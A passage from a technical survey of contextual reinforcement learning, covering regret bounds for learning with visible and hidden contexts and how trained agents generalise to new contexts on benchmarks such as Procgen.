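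Their algorithm, KWIK_LR-Rmax, must also detect when its predictions are unreliable. Before each episode, its KWIK ("knows what it knows") regression returns either a prediction guaranteed to be accurate or "don't know", and the algorithm explores when it gets "don't know". If every patient so far had weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the clinic couldn't estimate the two bases separately, but it could still predict the next patient with the same weights. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound on the number of suboptimal episodes is of order $d^2H^4SA\max(d^2,S^2)/\varepsilon^5$, which grows polynomially with $d$ instead of exponentially.

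The assumption is strong, however, because the agent must observe the correct weights for each patient, and a laboratory report doesn't contain them. Modi and colleagues also warn that their guarantee depends on the mixture model being right. If the model is wrong, the known bounds for this kind of regression are again exponential in $d$.

### Generalised linear and linear models

A generalised linear model removes the restriction on the context, which can then be any list of measurements. Modi and Tewari (2020), in *No-regret Exploration in Contextual Reinforcement Learning*, give each state-action pair a table of unknown weights $W_{sa}$, with one row for each possible next state. The model multiplies the context $x$ by this table and converts the results into probabilities. In the most familiar version, the multinomial logit model, the conversion is

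$$P^x(s_i \mid s,a) = \frac{\exp\big(W_{sa}^{(i)} x\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(W_{sa}^{(j)} x\big)},$$

where $W_{sa}^{(i)}$ is the row for next state $s_i$.

The conversion matters because a straight line can go outside the range from 0 to 1. Suppose a drug works for 57% of patients whose kidney score is −1 and for 75% of those whose score is 0. A straight line through these points predicts 111% at a score of 2. A logit curve through the same points predicts about 94%.

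Modi and Tewari's algorithm is optimistic, like LinUCB. It estimates the weights, adds an uncertainty bonus to the estimated reward of each state-action pair, and follows the best policy for the resulting MDP. Its regret over $T$ episodes is of order $dSH^2\sqrt{AT}$ for mixtures of base MDPs, which are a special case of the model, and $dS^3H^2\sqrt{AT}$ for the logit model. With 100 states, the logit bound is 10,000 times the mixture bound. The lower bound for both is of order $H\sqrt{dSAT}$.

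Modi and Tewari note that an agent whose average regret shrinks to zero could still have infinitely many suboptimal episodes if they become rare enough. They show that the number of suboptimal episodes for their algorithm grows only polylogarithmically with $T$.

*Linear contextual MDPs* use a different kind of linearity. The designer supplies a feature vector $\phi(s,a;c)$ for every state, action and context, and the transition probabilities are

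$$P^c(s' \mid s,a) = \big\langle \phi(s,a;c),\, \mu(s') \big\rangle,$$

where the unknown vectors $\mu(s')$ are the same in every context. Deng and colleagues gave an algorithm for this model in 2024. Qian, Hu and Simchi-Levi (2024) object in *Offline Oracle-Efficient Learning for Contextual MDPs via Layerwise Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff* that the assumption is restrictive when the states form a finite list. The natural features then are a 1 for the current state-action pair and 0 for all others. These features do not change with the context, so neither do the transition probabilities, and the family shrinks to a single MDP.

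Richer features avoid the problem, but they add dimensions, and the regret bound depends on the number of dimensions. For example, a mixture of five base MDPs with 100 states and two actions fits the linear form if each state-action pair has five features, one for each mixture weight, for a total of 1,000.

### Any realizable class

The most general approach assumes no particular form for how rewards and transitions depend on the context. As in SquareCB, the designer picks a class of candidate models and assumes that it contains the true one. A contextual MDP requires two classes, $\mathcal{F}$ for the rewards and $\mathcal{P}$ for the transition probabilities, and a regression oracle for each. Regret then depends on $\log(|\mathcal{F}||\mathcal{P}|)$ instead of the number of contexts.

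Levy and Mansour's 2026 bandit algorithm bases its bonus on how often its earlier policies would have chosen an arm in the new context, which it can calculate exactly because those policies are known. In an MDP, the agent must also work out how often its earlier policies would have reached a given state in the new context. This is harder because it depends on unknown transition probabilities.

The *occupancy measure* makes this precise. Write $q_h(s,a \mid \pi, P)$ for the probability that an agent following policy $\pi$ under transition probabilities $P$ is in state $s$ at step $h$ and takes action $a$ there. The value of a policy is the sum of these probabilities times the rewards,

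$$V(\pi) = \sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a \mid \pi, P)\, r(s,a).$$

For a new context $c$, the sum of $q_h(s,a \mid \pi_i^c, P^c)$ over all earlier policies $\pi_i$ is the expected number of visits to $(s,a)$ at step $h$ if every earlier episode had been run in context $c$. A large sum suggests that the fitted model is accurate there, because the oracle's guarantee limits the model's total error, averaged over contexts, on the states and actions the earlier policies would have visited.

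In the two-visit clinic, suppose that 100 earlier policies would all treat the new patient at the first visit and, if the pressure is then controlled, stop treatment at the second. The clinic wants to know how much evidence it has about untreated patients with controlled pressure at the second visit. If the new patient is a responder, the occupancy measure is 0.80 for each policy, and the sum is 80 visits. For a non-responder, the sum is 25. If the fitted model misclassifies a non-responder as a responder, the clinic overestimates its evidence more than threefold, and an exploration bonus inversely proportional to the number of visits is too small by the same factor. The agent therefore needs a good model to identify where it has too little data.

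The problem is easier if the context changes only the rewards, as when the goal moves around an empty grid. Levy and Mansour (2022) treat this case separately in *Optimism in Face of a Context*. Because the transition probabilities are the same in every context, the agent can estimate them by counting transitions across all contexts, and it needs the function class only for the rewards.

### Four regret bounds

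Four algorithms handle unknown, context-dependent transition probabilities, and all assume that contexts are drawn independently from one distribution. RM-UCDD (Levy and Mansour, 2022) also assumes *minimum reachability*, meaning that every policy reaches every state, in every context, with probability at least $p_{\min}$. The algorithm can then use $p_{\min}$ instead of estimating how often the agent reaches a state.

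This assumption fails in many simple problems. If transitions are deterministic and there is a choice of route, some policy always misses some state, so $p_{\min}$ is zero. With 100 possible states at a step, $p_{\min}$ can't exceed 0.01. Levy, Cassel and colleagues add that the agent can't estimate $p_{\min}$ during learning, because it typically sees each context only once. Levy and Mansour sketched a way to drop the assumption by fitting a model in which every transition has a small chance of leading to a random state. Regret then grows as $T^{3/4}$, so ten times as many episodes multiply it by 5.6 instead of 3.2.

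E-UC³RL, the algorithm of Levy, Cassel and colleagues, uses estimated occupancy measures. The oracle's model for a given context can change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, and these estimates change with it. The algorithm therefore evaluates each earlier policy under the model the agent had when it used that policy, and never revises the result.

To bound the error this causes, the paper assumes a limit on the *Eluder dimension* of $\mathcal{P}$. This is roughly the length of the longest sequence of observations in which each one could still surprise someone who knew all the earlier ones. It is small for linear models, but about a million for a class like the one that made optimism fail in bandits, in which each of a million functions differs from the true function in just one context.

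LOLIPOP, from Qian and colleagues, needs neither assumption. It extends an offline-oracle version of SquareCB to many steps. Each epoch has $H$ segments, one for each step of the episode, and the agent uses the data from segment $h$ only to model step $h$. In each segment, it builds a small set of exploratory policies and samples from them by inverse gap weighting, which gives policies with lower estimated values lower probabilities. To estimate how often a policy reaches each state, it uses "trusted" occupancy measures, which leave out transitions the agent is unlikely to reach.

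OPO-CMDP, which Levy and colleagues published in February 2026, also needs no structural assumption. It is the multi-step version of Levy and Mansour's policy-optimisation algorithm for bandits. It evaluates all earlier policies under the newest model, the obvious choice that the analysis of E-UC³RL had avoided. The proof considers three cases for each context:

- If the newest model is inaccurate for the context, the bonuses may be wrong. The oracle's guarantee keeps such cases rare enough.
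- If the model is accurate but the earlier policies would seldom have visited a state-action pair, the bonus is already as large as it should be.
- If the model is accurate and the earlier policies would have visited the pair often, the estimated number of visits is at least a sixth of the true expected number.

In the table, $L$ stands for $\log(|\mathcal{F}||\mathcal{P}|)$ and $d_E$ for the Eluder dimension. The bounds leave out constants and other logarithmic factors.

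| Algorithm | Assumption besides realizability | Regret bound | Effect of doubling the states |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-UCDD | Minimum reachability $p_{\min}$ | $(H + 1/p_{\min})\,H S^{3/2}\sqrt{ATL}$ | × 2.8 if $p_{\min}$ stays the same |
| E-UC³RL | Eluder dimension at most $d_E$ | $H^3\sqrt{d_E\,SATL}$ | × 1.4 if $d_E$ stays the same |
| LOLIPOP | None | $\sqrt{H^7S^4A^3TL}$ | × 4 |
| OPO-CMDP | None | $H^4\sqrt{SATL}$ | × 1.4 |

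The last column assumes that $L$ stays the same, although a larger state space will often need larger function classes.

The powers of $H$ are not directly comparable. Qian and colleagues limit the total reward of an episode to 1, while the other three papers limit the reward of each step to 1, so the total can reach $H$. LOLIPOP also allows the same state to occur at every step, with different transition probabilities at each step. The other analyses give each step its own states, which can make $S$ up to $H$ times larger for the same problem.

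LOLIPOP has the worst dependence on states and actions, but it uses its oracle far less often. Over ten million episodes of 20 steps, it fits a model about 380 times, while OPO-CMDP fits two models after every episode. Like the bandit algorithm, OPO-CMDP must recompute all its earlier policies for each new context. Its updates are simple, though, whereas LOLIPOP has to construct and maintain a set of exploratory policies, which Levy and colleagues consider impractical.

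### How close the bounds are to the best possible

Levy and Mansour also proved a lower bound. In their construction, the agent knows the transition probabilities, which are the same in every context, and has to learn only the rewards. Almost every state contains a separate contextual bandit, built like the hard case of Agarwal, Dudík and colleagues. For any algorithm, there is a problem of this kind on which its regret is at least of order

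$$\sqrt{\frac{T H S A \log |\mathcal{G}|}{\log A}},$$

where $\mathcal{G}$ is the class of candidate reward functions for a single state.

The upper bounds of LOLIPOP and OPO-CMDP match this lower bound in the number of episodes, since all three grow as $\sqrt{T}$. OPO-CMDP's bound also matches it in the number of actions, up to a logarithmic factor, while LOLIPOP's grows as $A^{3/2}$. Neither matches it in the horizon $H$. OPO-CMDP's bound is larger by a factor of $H^{3.5}$, which is about 6,000 for a clinic with twelve visits.

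Levy and colleagues describe their result as matching the lower bound in everything except $H$, but whether it matches in the number of states $S$ depends on how one counts functions. The upper bound uses $\mathcal{F}$, in which each function covers all states. If each state can have any function in $\mathcal{G}$, as in Levy and Mansour's construction, then $\log|\mathcal{F}| = S\log|\mathcal{G}|$. In that case, OPO-CMDP's bound grows in proportion to $S$ and the lower bound only as $\sqrt{S}$. With 100 states, this widens the gap between them by another factor of ten.

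### When an adversary picks the contexts

An offline oracle's guarantee covers only new contexts drawn from the same distribution as the old ones. If a clinic has treated only adults and children begin to arrive, the guarantee doesn't apply to the children. The bonuses of the four algorithms in the table depend on the oracle's guarantee. By contrast, the guarantees of Cover-Rmax and of the methods for mixtures and generalised linear models hold for any order of contexts, because the assumed structure links every new context to the old ones.

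For general function classes, the remedy is an online oracle, whose guarantee holds for any sequence of contexts. Foster and colleagues gave the first such method for contextual MDPs in 2021. Levy, Cohen and colleagues (2023) simplified the approach in *Efficient Rate Optimal Regret for Adversarial Contextual MDPs Using Online Function Approximation*, with an algorithm named OMG-CMDP!. In each episode, it takes the oracles' current predictions for the new context and chooses the occupancy measure $q$ that maximises

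$$\sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\,\hat f(c,s,a) + \frac{1}{\gamma}\sum_{h,s,a} \log q_h(s,a),$$

where $\hat f$ is the predicted reward. Any occupancy measure corresponds to a policy, which the agent then follows.

The first sum is the predicted value of the policy. The second falls towards minus infinity if any probability approaches zero, so the best solution gives every state-action pair some chance of a visit. This replaces the bonus for uncertainty, which the agent can't calculate when an adversary picks the contexts. With a horizon of 1 and a single state, maximising this expression gives each arm $a$ the probability

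$$p(a) = \frac{1}{1/p(b) + \gamma\big(\hat f(b) - \hat f(a)\big)},$$

where $b$ is the arm with the highest prediction. This is SquareCB's rule with $1/p(b)$ in place of $K$.

For finite classes, the regret is of order $H^{2.5}\sqrt{SAT(L + H\log(1/\delta))}$, where $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails. An adversary therefore doesn't worsen the known dependence on states, actions or episodes, and the 2023 bound for OMG-CMDP! has a lower power of $H$ than the bound for OPO-CMDP. The drawback is that OMG-CMDP! needs an online oracle, while practical deep reinforcement learning usually fits its models to stored data.

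### Neural networks

These results offer limited guidance about agents built from neural networks. The regret bounds above for general function classes do not depend on the number of contexts, but they all grow with the number of states $S$. Cart-pole's state is continuous, so $S$ and the bounds are infinite.

The theory also assumes that the class contains the true model and that the oracle finds the best-fitting function in the class. Researchers train networks by gradient descent, which is not guaranteed in general to find the best fit, and nobody can check whether some setting of a network's weights exactly reproduces a real patient's responses. The papers allow for infinite classes by replacing the number of functions with a measure of how many are meaningfully different, but the results still require both assumptions.

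Levy and colleagues note that OPO-CMDP belongs to the same family as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular method for training neural-network agents. OPO-CMDP's guarantee doesn't carry over to PPO, though, because it depends on recomputing every earlier policy for each new context and on adding a bonus based on occupancy measures, and standard PPO does neither.

Even when all the assumptions hold, the bounds are too loose to estimate how much data an agent needs. With twelve visits, 100 states, two actions, and a million candidate functions each for rewards and transitions, OPO-CMDP's bound drops below the largest possible regret of $TH$ only after about 16 billion patients, ignoring constants and the remaining logarithms. The bounds show how regret grows, but they are worst-case limits, so an agent may learn far faster on a particular problem.

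These regret bounds also describe an agent that keeps learning from every episode. None of them measures how well a network trained on 200 game levels performs on new levels after training stops.

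## What if the agent cannot see the context, or the context changes?

The algorithms in the previous section all observe the context before they act. Hallak and colleagues, who introduced the contextual MDP, were mainly interested in agents that cannot observe it. Their motivating example is a website with no profile of its visitor. The visitor's age and gender affect the transition probabilities between pages, but the site observes only which pages the visitor opens. The same problem arises when a child borrows a parent's tablet.

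A contextual MDP with a hidden context is a special kind of POMDP, because the hidden part stays fixed during an episode and evidence about it accumulates.

### Memory as a substitute for the context

*Contextual Intelligence* (Biedenkapp, 2026) gives a small example in which the context and the action are each 0 or 1. The reward is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Suppose both contexts are equally likely and an episode lasts ten steps.

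A context-blind policy without memory picks action 1 with some fixed probability $p$. It earns $p$ per step on average in context 0 and $1-p$ in context 1, so its overall average is 0.5 whatever $p$ is, and more training can't improve it.

A policy with memory can try action 1 and look at the reward. If the reward is 1, the context is 0 and the policy keeps choosing action 1. If the reward is 0, the context is 1 and the policy switches. The first step earns 0.5 on average and each of the other nine earns 1, which gives (0.5 + 9)/10 = 0.95 per step. A context-aware policy earns 1. The memory has to include past rewards because the state contains no information about the context here. Memory doesn't help if the episode lasts only one step.

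Usually one observation doesn't settle the matter, and the agent has to keep a *belief*, a probability for each possible context. Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021), in *RL for Latent MDPs*, study the case in which chance picks one of $M$ MDPs at the start of each episode and doesn't reveal which. They call this a *latent MDP*. If the agent knows the $M$ MDPs, it can update its belief $b(m)$ in MDP $m$ after every step:

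$$b_{t+1}(m) = \frac{b_t(m)\, P_m(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\, R_m(r_t \mid s_t, a_t)}{\sum_{m'} b_t(m')\, P_{m'}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\, R_{m'}(r_t \mid s_t, a_t)}.$$

Suppose the clinic without the blood test now sees each patient several times. It starts with a belief of 0.5 that the patient is a responder. The drug leaves blood pressure high in 20% of responders and 75% of non-responders, so one failure lowers the belief to 0.21, and a second lowers it to 0.07. At the last visit where a prescription can still help, the drug is worth giving if the belief is above 0.09. The clinic should therefore try again after one failure and stop after two.

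If the clinic withholds the drug, it learns nothing about which kind of patient it has, because untreated patients of both kinds have the same 10% chance of improving. Early in an episode, it can therefore be worth prescribing the drug partly for the information.

### Cluster, explore, classify, exploit

Hallak and colleagues assumed that the agent doesn't know the MDPs either, and knows only that there is a small number $K$ of them. Their method has four stages.

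1. Cluster: sort all earlier episodes into $K$ groups with similar transitions, and estimate one transition table from each group.
2. Explore: at the start of a new episode, act at random for a set number of steps.
3. Classify: compare the transitions seen so far with the $K$ tables, and pick the closest.
4. Exploit: follow the best policy for that table until the episode ends.

The agent repeats the clustering after each batch of episodes. Clustering works without labels because all the steps of one episode share a context, but the episodes must be long. In a simulation with five contexts, 100 states and two actions, it failed completely on episodes shorter than about 4,000 steps and almost always succeeded at 8,000. Those lengths give about 20 and 40 visits to each of the 200 state-action pairs. More episodes improved the clusters only if the episodes were long enough.

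Acting at random is a crude way to explore, and Hallak and colleagues left the question of a better method open. Taking whichever action best separates the contexts may not work well, because that action could lead to a part of the state space where the contexts look alike.

Regret measured against an agent that knows the context from the start always grows in proportion to the number of episodes, because each episode has a new hidden context and the learner loses some reward before identifying it. In the binary example, the policy with memory loses 0.5 per episode, or 500 over a thousand episodes, although no agent that starts without the context could do better.

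A fairer benchmark is the best policy that also has to infer the context, the solution of the POMDP. It earns 9.5 per episode in the binary example, so the policy with memory has zero regret and the one without has a regret of 4.5 per episode. Hallak and colleagues mentioned this option but didn't adopt it because it requires a probability distribution over contexts, and they wanted to allow contexts in any order.

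Kwon and colleagues did adopt it, but computing the best policy is PSPACE-hard even for an agent that knows all $M$ MDPs, so nobody expects an efficient exact method. If rewards are never negative, the agent can still get at least $1/M$ of the optimum by playing the best policy for one well-chosen context in every episode. The optimal value is a sum of $M$ contributions, one from each context, so the largest is at least $1/M$ of the total, and the best policy for that context collects at least that much. In the binary example, this means always choosing the same action, which earns 5 out of 9.5.

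### How much data a hidden context costs

Learning five visible contexts separately takes roughly five times as much data as learning one, but hiding them can be far more expensive. Kwon and colleagues proved that for some latent MDPs, any learner needs at least on the order of

$$\frac{(SA/M)^M}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best. With 100 states and five actions, the numerator is 62,500 for two contexts and ten billion for five. The hard case resembles the combination lock from the start of the report. One sequence of $M$ actions earns a reward of 1, and only in one of the contexts. Every wrong sequence earns nothing and gives the agent no information, so it can't work out the right one action by action.

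Most later results avoid this case by assuming that the agent can eventually identify the context. If the agent learns the context at the end of each episode, as when a blood test comes back after the last visit, the difficulty no longer grows exponentially with $M$. For this setting, Kwon and colleagues give an algorithm with regret of order $HS\sqrt{MAN}$, where $N$ is the total number of actions taken.

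The agent can also work out the context if the MDPs are *separated*, meaning that any two MDPs have clearly different transition probabilities or rewards for every state and action. Kwon and colleagues' algorithm gets the same regret in this case if it starts with fairly good estimates of the MDPs. In their simulations with seven contexts, the learner got stuck with a poor policy when its starting estimates were bad.

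How long must an episode be? Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs*, nearly settled this. Let $\delta$ be the separation, so that for every state and action, some set of next states is at least $\delta$ more likely in one MDP than in another. They proved that learning from a polynomial number of episodes is impossible unless the horizon is at least on the order of

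$$\frac{\log(M/\varepsilon)}{\delta^2},$$

which is about how many steps it takes to identify the context with an error probability of $\varepsilon$. They also gave an algorithm that works at a horizon of order $\log(MS/\varepsilon\delta)/\delta^2$. For five contexts, 100 states, $\delta = 0.25$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, these formulas give about 100 and 200 steps, constants aside. Earlier methods, including that of Hallak and colleagues, needed episodes long enough to visit every state-action pair many times.

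Separation is a demanding condition. In the clinic, responders and non-responders differ only when they take the drug, so $\delta$ is zero. Chen and colleagues also study weaker conditions, including one that requires separation only under an optimal policy, but this needs further assumptions.

*RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable* (Kwon, Mannor and colleagues, 2024) drops the separation assumption. Its algorithm keeps every model that is consistent with the data so far. It looks for a policy for which two of these models make different predictions, runs a series of experiments based on that policy, and discards the models that turn out wrong. It stops when the remaining models agree about every policy.

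Without structural assumptions, earlier methods needed a number of episodes that grew as $A^H$, about $10^{15}$ for two actions and 50 steps. The new bound is a polynomial in $S$ and $A$ raised to the power $M$, which matches the form of the 2021 lower bound. It is useful for two or three hidden contexts but helps very little with twenty. It limits the number of episodes but not the amount of computation.

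### Hidden numbers instead of hidden labels

Latent MDPs have a finite list of contexts, which suits user types better than physical quantities. *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, 2013) instead describes the context with a few hidden numbers, which stay fixed for the whole task and can take infinitely many values. For example, an agent might pick up a bat of unknown weight and length. As with pole length in cart-pole, the dynamics usually change smoothly with these numbers, so experience with a few bats helps with the next one.

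This method doesn't need the values of the hidden numbers. It models the change in each state variable as a weighted sum of functions of the state, using the same functions for every task but weights specific to each one. The agent learns the functions from a large set of old data, so for a new task it has to estimate only the weights.

They tested the predictions on cart-pole, using data from seven earlier combinations of pole mass and length and 50 steps from each new one. Their method's squared error in predicting the change in the pole's rate of rotation was about a sixth that of a model that pooled all the data, and about a fifteenth that of a model that used only the 50 new steps. It did no better than pooling for the cart's position and the pole's angle, because the next value of each depends only on its current value and speed. *Robust and Efficient Transfer Learning with Hidden Parameter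 Markov Decision Processes* (2017) replaced the regression technique, which scaled badly to large problems.

With neural networks, the usual approach is to train an *encoder* that turns recent transitions into a few numbers, which the policy receives along with the state. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad, 2024) compares two ways of training the encoder. One trains it first, to help predict the next state, and then freezes it. The other trains it together with the policy, so that it learns only what the policy needs. The table gives the total reward over training, in thousands, averaged over ten runs.

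| Task (what varies) | Context hidden, no memory | Context given | Encoder trained first | Encoder trained with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (time between steps) | 287 | 284 | 285 | 286 |
| Pendulum (length) | −116 | −81 | −109 | −79 |
| Mountain car (engine power) | 2 | 1,105 | 104 | 511 |
| Four-legged robot (body mass) | 58 | −21 | 54 | 62 |

Hiding the context made almost no difference in cart-pole but ruined performance in mountain car. Engine power in mountain car can be negative, which presumably reverses the effect of the controls, as in the binary example. Joint training recovered about half of the performance lost there. For the four-legged robot, a policy given the true mass did worse than one given no context, so seeing the context doesn't always help a neural network.

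Ndir and colleagues never show the policy the context in the last two columns, but their training procedure does use it. The encoder must receive transitions from a single context, so the stored data include a label showing which transitions share a context.

### Old records without labels

Sometimes there are no such labels, for example if a hospital has merged the records of several clinics. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that learn only from stored data. They prove that unlabelled data from many context-MDPs look like data from a single averaged MDP with transition probabilities

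$$\bar P(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_c\big[P^c(s' \mid s,a)\,\mu_c(s,a)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mu_c(s,a)\big]},$$

where $\mu_c(s,a)$ is how often the data from context $c$ contain action $a$ in state $s$. The rewards average in the same way. The average thus depends on who collected the data and how, as well as on the contexts.

Their example has one step, three actions and two equally likely contexts, $v$ and $w$. The data come from someone who could see the context. In $v$, this person nearly always took action 1 and occasionally took action 2. In $w$, they always took action 3.

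| Action | Reward in $v$ | Reward in $w$ | True average | Average in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An agent that trusts the records chooses action 1 or 3 and earns 0 on average, while action 2 would have earned 0.5. This happens because the records contain actions 1 and 3 only in the contexts where they work. Context labels would reveal this gap, but they wouldn't be enough to find the best action, because nobody ever tried action 2 in context $w$.

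The proof treats each step of an episode separately, so it doesn't rule out clustering whole episodes as Hallak and colleagues did. If the records come from the binary example and someone chose action 1 ten times in a row within an episode, the ten rewards are identical. In the averaged MDP, each reward is a separate coin toss, so all ten match with probability 1/512. A learner can use this difference only if it compares steps within an episode.

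### Contexts that move

So far the hidden context has stayed fixed for a whole episode. Suppose that in the binary example it flips with probability 0.1 between steps. Each reward still reveals the current context, but the next context matches it only 90% of the time. The policy with memory now averages (0.5 + 9 × 0.9)/10 = 0.86 instead of 0.95. If the context flips with probability 0.5, memory doesn't help and the average falls back to 0.5.

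Feng, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Ada-Diffuser*, analyse hidden contexts that drift in this way, such as wind acting on a walking robot. They prove that four consecutive observations are in principle enough to determine how likely each value of the context is, up to a relabelling, which is harmless because a policy only needs to tell the contexts apart. One of the four observations comes after the step being analysed, so the agent learns about the wind with a slight delay. The proof also requires different contexts to have visibly different effects on the transitions. *A Direct Approach for Handling Contextual Bandits with Latent State Dynamics* (2026) studies a related bandit problem, in which a hidden state changes at random from round to round and generates the contexts that the learner sees.

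In these models the context changes by itself. *Reinforcement Learning with History-Dependent Dynamic Contexts* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2023) lets the agent's past actions influence the context too. Its main example is a recommendation system whose user becomes more or less engaged depending on everything the system has suggested so far. The agent sees each context only after acting.

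If the next context depends only on the current state, action and context, the context can be included in the state as before, and this case poses no new problem.

A dependence on the whole history is harder, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. Tennenholtz and colleagues therefore assume that the past acts through a running total. For a recommendation system, the simplest version is

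$$g_{t+1} = \alpha\, g_t + \beta\, u_t,$$

where $g_t$ is the user's engagement, $u_t$ the user's opinion of the item at step $t$, $\beta$ the user's sensitivity, and $\alpha$ a number between 0 and 1 that makes old events fade. The total determines the probability of each next context. The agent can then replace the entire history with $g_t$, and the problem is an MDP again. It still has to learn how each item affects the total, and the algorithm does so with regret that grows as the square root of the number of episodes.

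Tennenholtz and colleagues also built a practical version on top of MuZero, an algorithm that plans with a learned model, and tested it on simulated film recommendations lasting 300 steps. It beat both plain MuZero and a variant that received the last 30 observations, except at $\alpha = 0.1$, where an event's effect drops to 1% within two steps and the variant won. Its lead was larger when effects faded more slowly. With $\alpha = 0.99$, an event still has 74% of its effect after 30 steps, so a 30-step window misses a lot. The simulated users followed the running-total model exactly, which real users may not.

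### When is a context really a state?

Biedenkapp proposes dividing contexts into two kinds. *Allogenic* contexts come from the environment, such as gravity, the length of a robot's limbs or the layout of a map. *Autogenic* contexts come from the agent's own behaviour, such as its battery level, the wear on its motors or a goal it has set itself. He expects allogenic contexts to stay constant or jump occasionally and autogenic ones to drift during an episode, and argues that agents should process the two differently.

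By the rule we used to sort the clinic's variables, though, most autogenic contexts are states. Suppose a robot starts with two units of charge and has two steps. Sprinting earns 3 and uses both units, walking earns 2 and uses one, and an empty robot earns nothing. A designer who treats the charge as a fixed context will conclude that sprinting is better because it earns more per step. The robot then sprints once, runs out of charge, and earns 3 in total, whereas walking twice would have earned 4.

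Biedenkapp's example of an abrupt allogenic change is a robot that leaves a paved path to let a pedestrian pass and steps onto grass, which has different friction. The example isn't clear-cut, because the robot's own movement changed the friction underfoot. The map of surfaces is a context because the robot can't alter it, but the friction underfoot depends on both that map and the robot's position, which is a state.

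Variables that the agent's actions don't affect, such as wind, are the borderline cases between state and context. Wind can be included in the state without any loss, but modeling it separately takes less data, because the agent can learn how the wind changes from every step, whatever its state and action. With 100 states, five actions and ten wind speeds, the merged transition table has five million entries. Separate tables for how the wind changes and how the robot moves in each wind have about 500,000 in total. Pla and colleagues study an extreme case in which a new context is drawn independently at every step, so the wind table shrinks to a single row.

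A variable can be a context or a state whether or not the agent can see it. A user's engagement is a state because recommendations change it, even though the system never observes it directly. The weight of an unfamiliar bat is a context, even though the batter has to swing the bat to learn its weight.

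## How well do agents trained in some contexts perform in others?

Regret measures the reward an agent loses through mistakes while it learns, but many agents stop learning before anyone uses them. A company may train a robot in simulation and ship it with a fixed policy. A hospital that has to audit a treatment policy will not want to repeat the audit after every update. Such agents need to earn high return in contexts they did not meet in training, without further training. Researchers call this *zero-shot transfer*.

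In Kirk and colleagues' definition of the problem, an agent trains for a fixed number of steps on a training set of contexts, and its score is its average return on a test set. The policy may have a memory, so an agent that works out a new pole's length during a test episode still counts as zero-shot, as long as its memory is reset before the next episode.

Write $J_{\text{train}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{test}}(\pi)$ for the policy's average returns in the two sets. The *generalisation gap* is

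$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = J_{\text{train}}(\pi) - J_{\text{test}}(\pi).$$

The gap tells a user how far performance is likely to fall after training, but it is a poor measure of quality. Suppose three policies play the same game:

| Policy | Training return | Test return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Cautious | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Skilled, with some memorised levels | 9 | 6 | 3 |

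The random policy has the smallest generalisation gap because it performs equally badly everywhere, while the policy with the largest gap performs best on new levels. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend test return as the main measure. They would use the gap to break ties, or when a user cares more about predictable performance than high performance. The subtitle of *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) includes the phrase "missing random floor", and a gap means little without the random policy's score. The gap can also mislead if the test contexts are easier than the training ones, because an agent that generalises badly may then have a zero or negative gap.

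### Between the training contexts and beyond them

Mráz and Biedenkapp trained cart-pole agents on seven pole lengths from 0.35 to 0.75 and tested them on sixteen others. Four of these lay between the training values, to test *interpolation*, and twelve lay outside the training range, from 0.06 to 0.12 and from 0.92 to 1.32, to test *extrapolation*. Within the training range the agents came close to the maximum return of 500, so the training methods could be told apart only at the extreme lengths.

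Test contexts can also be new draws from the same distribution as the training contexts. If the context is a single number and the training sample is large, nearly every new draw falls between two training contexts, so the test measures interpolation. Interpolation isn't defined for game seeds, which are only labels. With several context variables, a test context can also combine familiar values in a new way. For example, a robot may be tested with a heavy load on a slippery floor after training on each condition separately.

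How quickly does performance fall with distance from the training context? Zhou, Cho and Wu (2026), in *Structure Detection for Contextual Reinforcement Learning*, trained separate policies in single contexts and ran each one in many others. They varied the mass of the cart in cart-pole, the size of a two-legged walker, and the rainfall in a crop-management simulation. In all three, the loss grew roughly in proportion to the distance between the contexts:

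$$J(\pi_x, y) \approx J(\pi_y, y) - \text{dist}(x, y),$$

where $\pi_x$ is the policy trained in context $x$, and $J(\pi_x, y)$ is its return in context $y$.

When this holds, choosing where to train is a clustering problem, in which the training contexts should be close to as many test contexts as possible. Suppose contexts run evenly from 0 to 1 and return falls by 100 per unit of distance from the training context. One policy, trained at 0.5, loses 25 on average. The best place for a second is 1/6 (or 5/6), which cuts the average loss to about 17 if each context uses its nearest policy. If the second is at 1/6, adding a third at 5/6 cuts the loss to about 8. Their method checks whether the data fit this pattern and switches to a more general statistical model if they don't. It did 12.49% better than the strongest earlier method, on a scale from choosing training contexts at random to an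 oracle that has every policy's return in every context in advance.

### The Procgen protocol

Procgen, OpenAI's collection of games with generated levels, tests agents on new levels from the same generator. The standard protocol trains an agent for 25 million steps on 200 levels of a game, then measures its average return over all the game's levels. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) also trains agents on 200 levels, numbered 0 to 199, and tests them on unlimited levels from number 200 onwards. The agents see a 64 by 64 pixel colour image of the game but not the level's seed.

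Researchers had tested agents on unseen levels before Procgen appeared, but many popular benchmarks tested agents in the same environment they had trained in. According to Kirk and colleagues, the resulting policies often failed when only the random seed that set the starting conditions changed. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) calls maze and heist the most difficult Procgen games for generalisation, and reports that, until a recent advance, methods did only slightly better than a random walk on their unseen levels.

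Researchers cannot tell from a low score on new levels why an agent failed. Levels generated from two seeds may differ in layout, colours, number of enemies or all of these, and researchers cannot control each factor separately. Kirk and colleagues argue that this limits what anyone can learn from a benchmark built only on seeds, and they recommend combining generated levels with variables that researchers can set.

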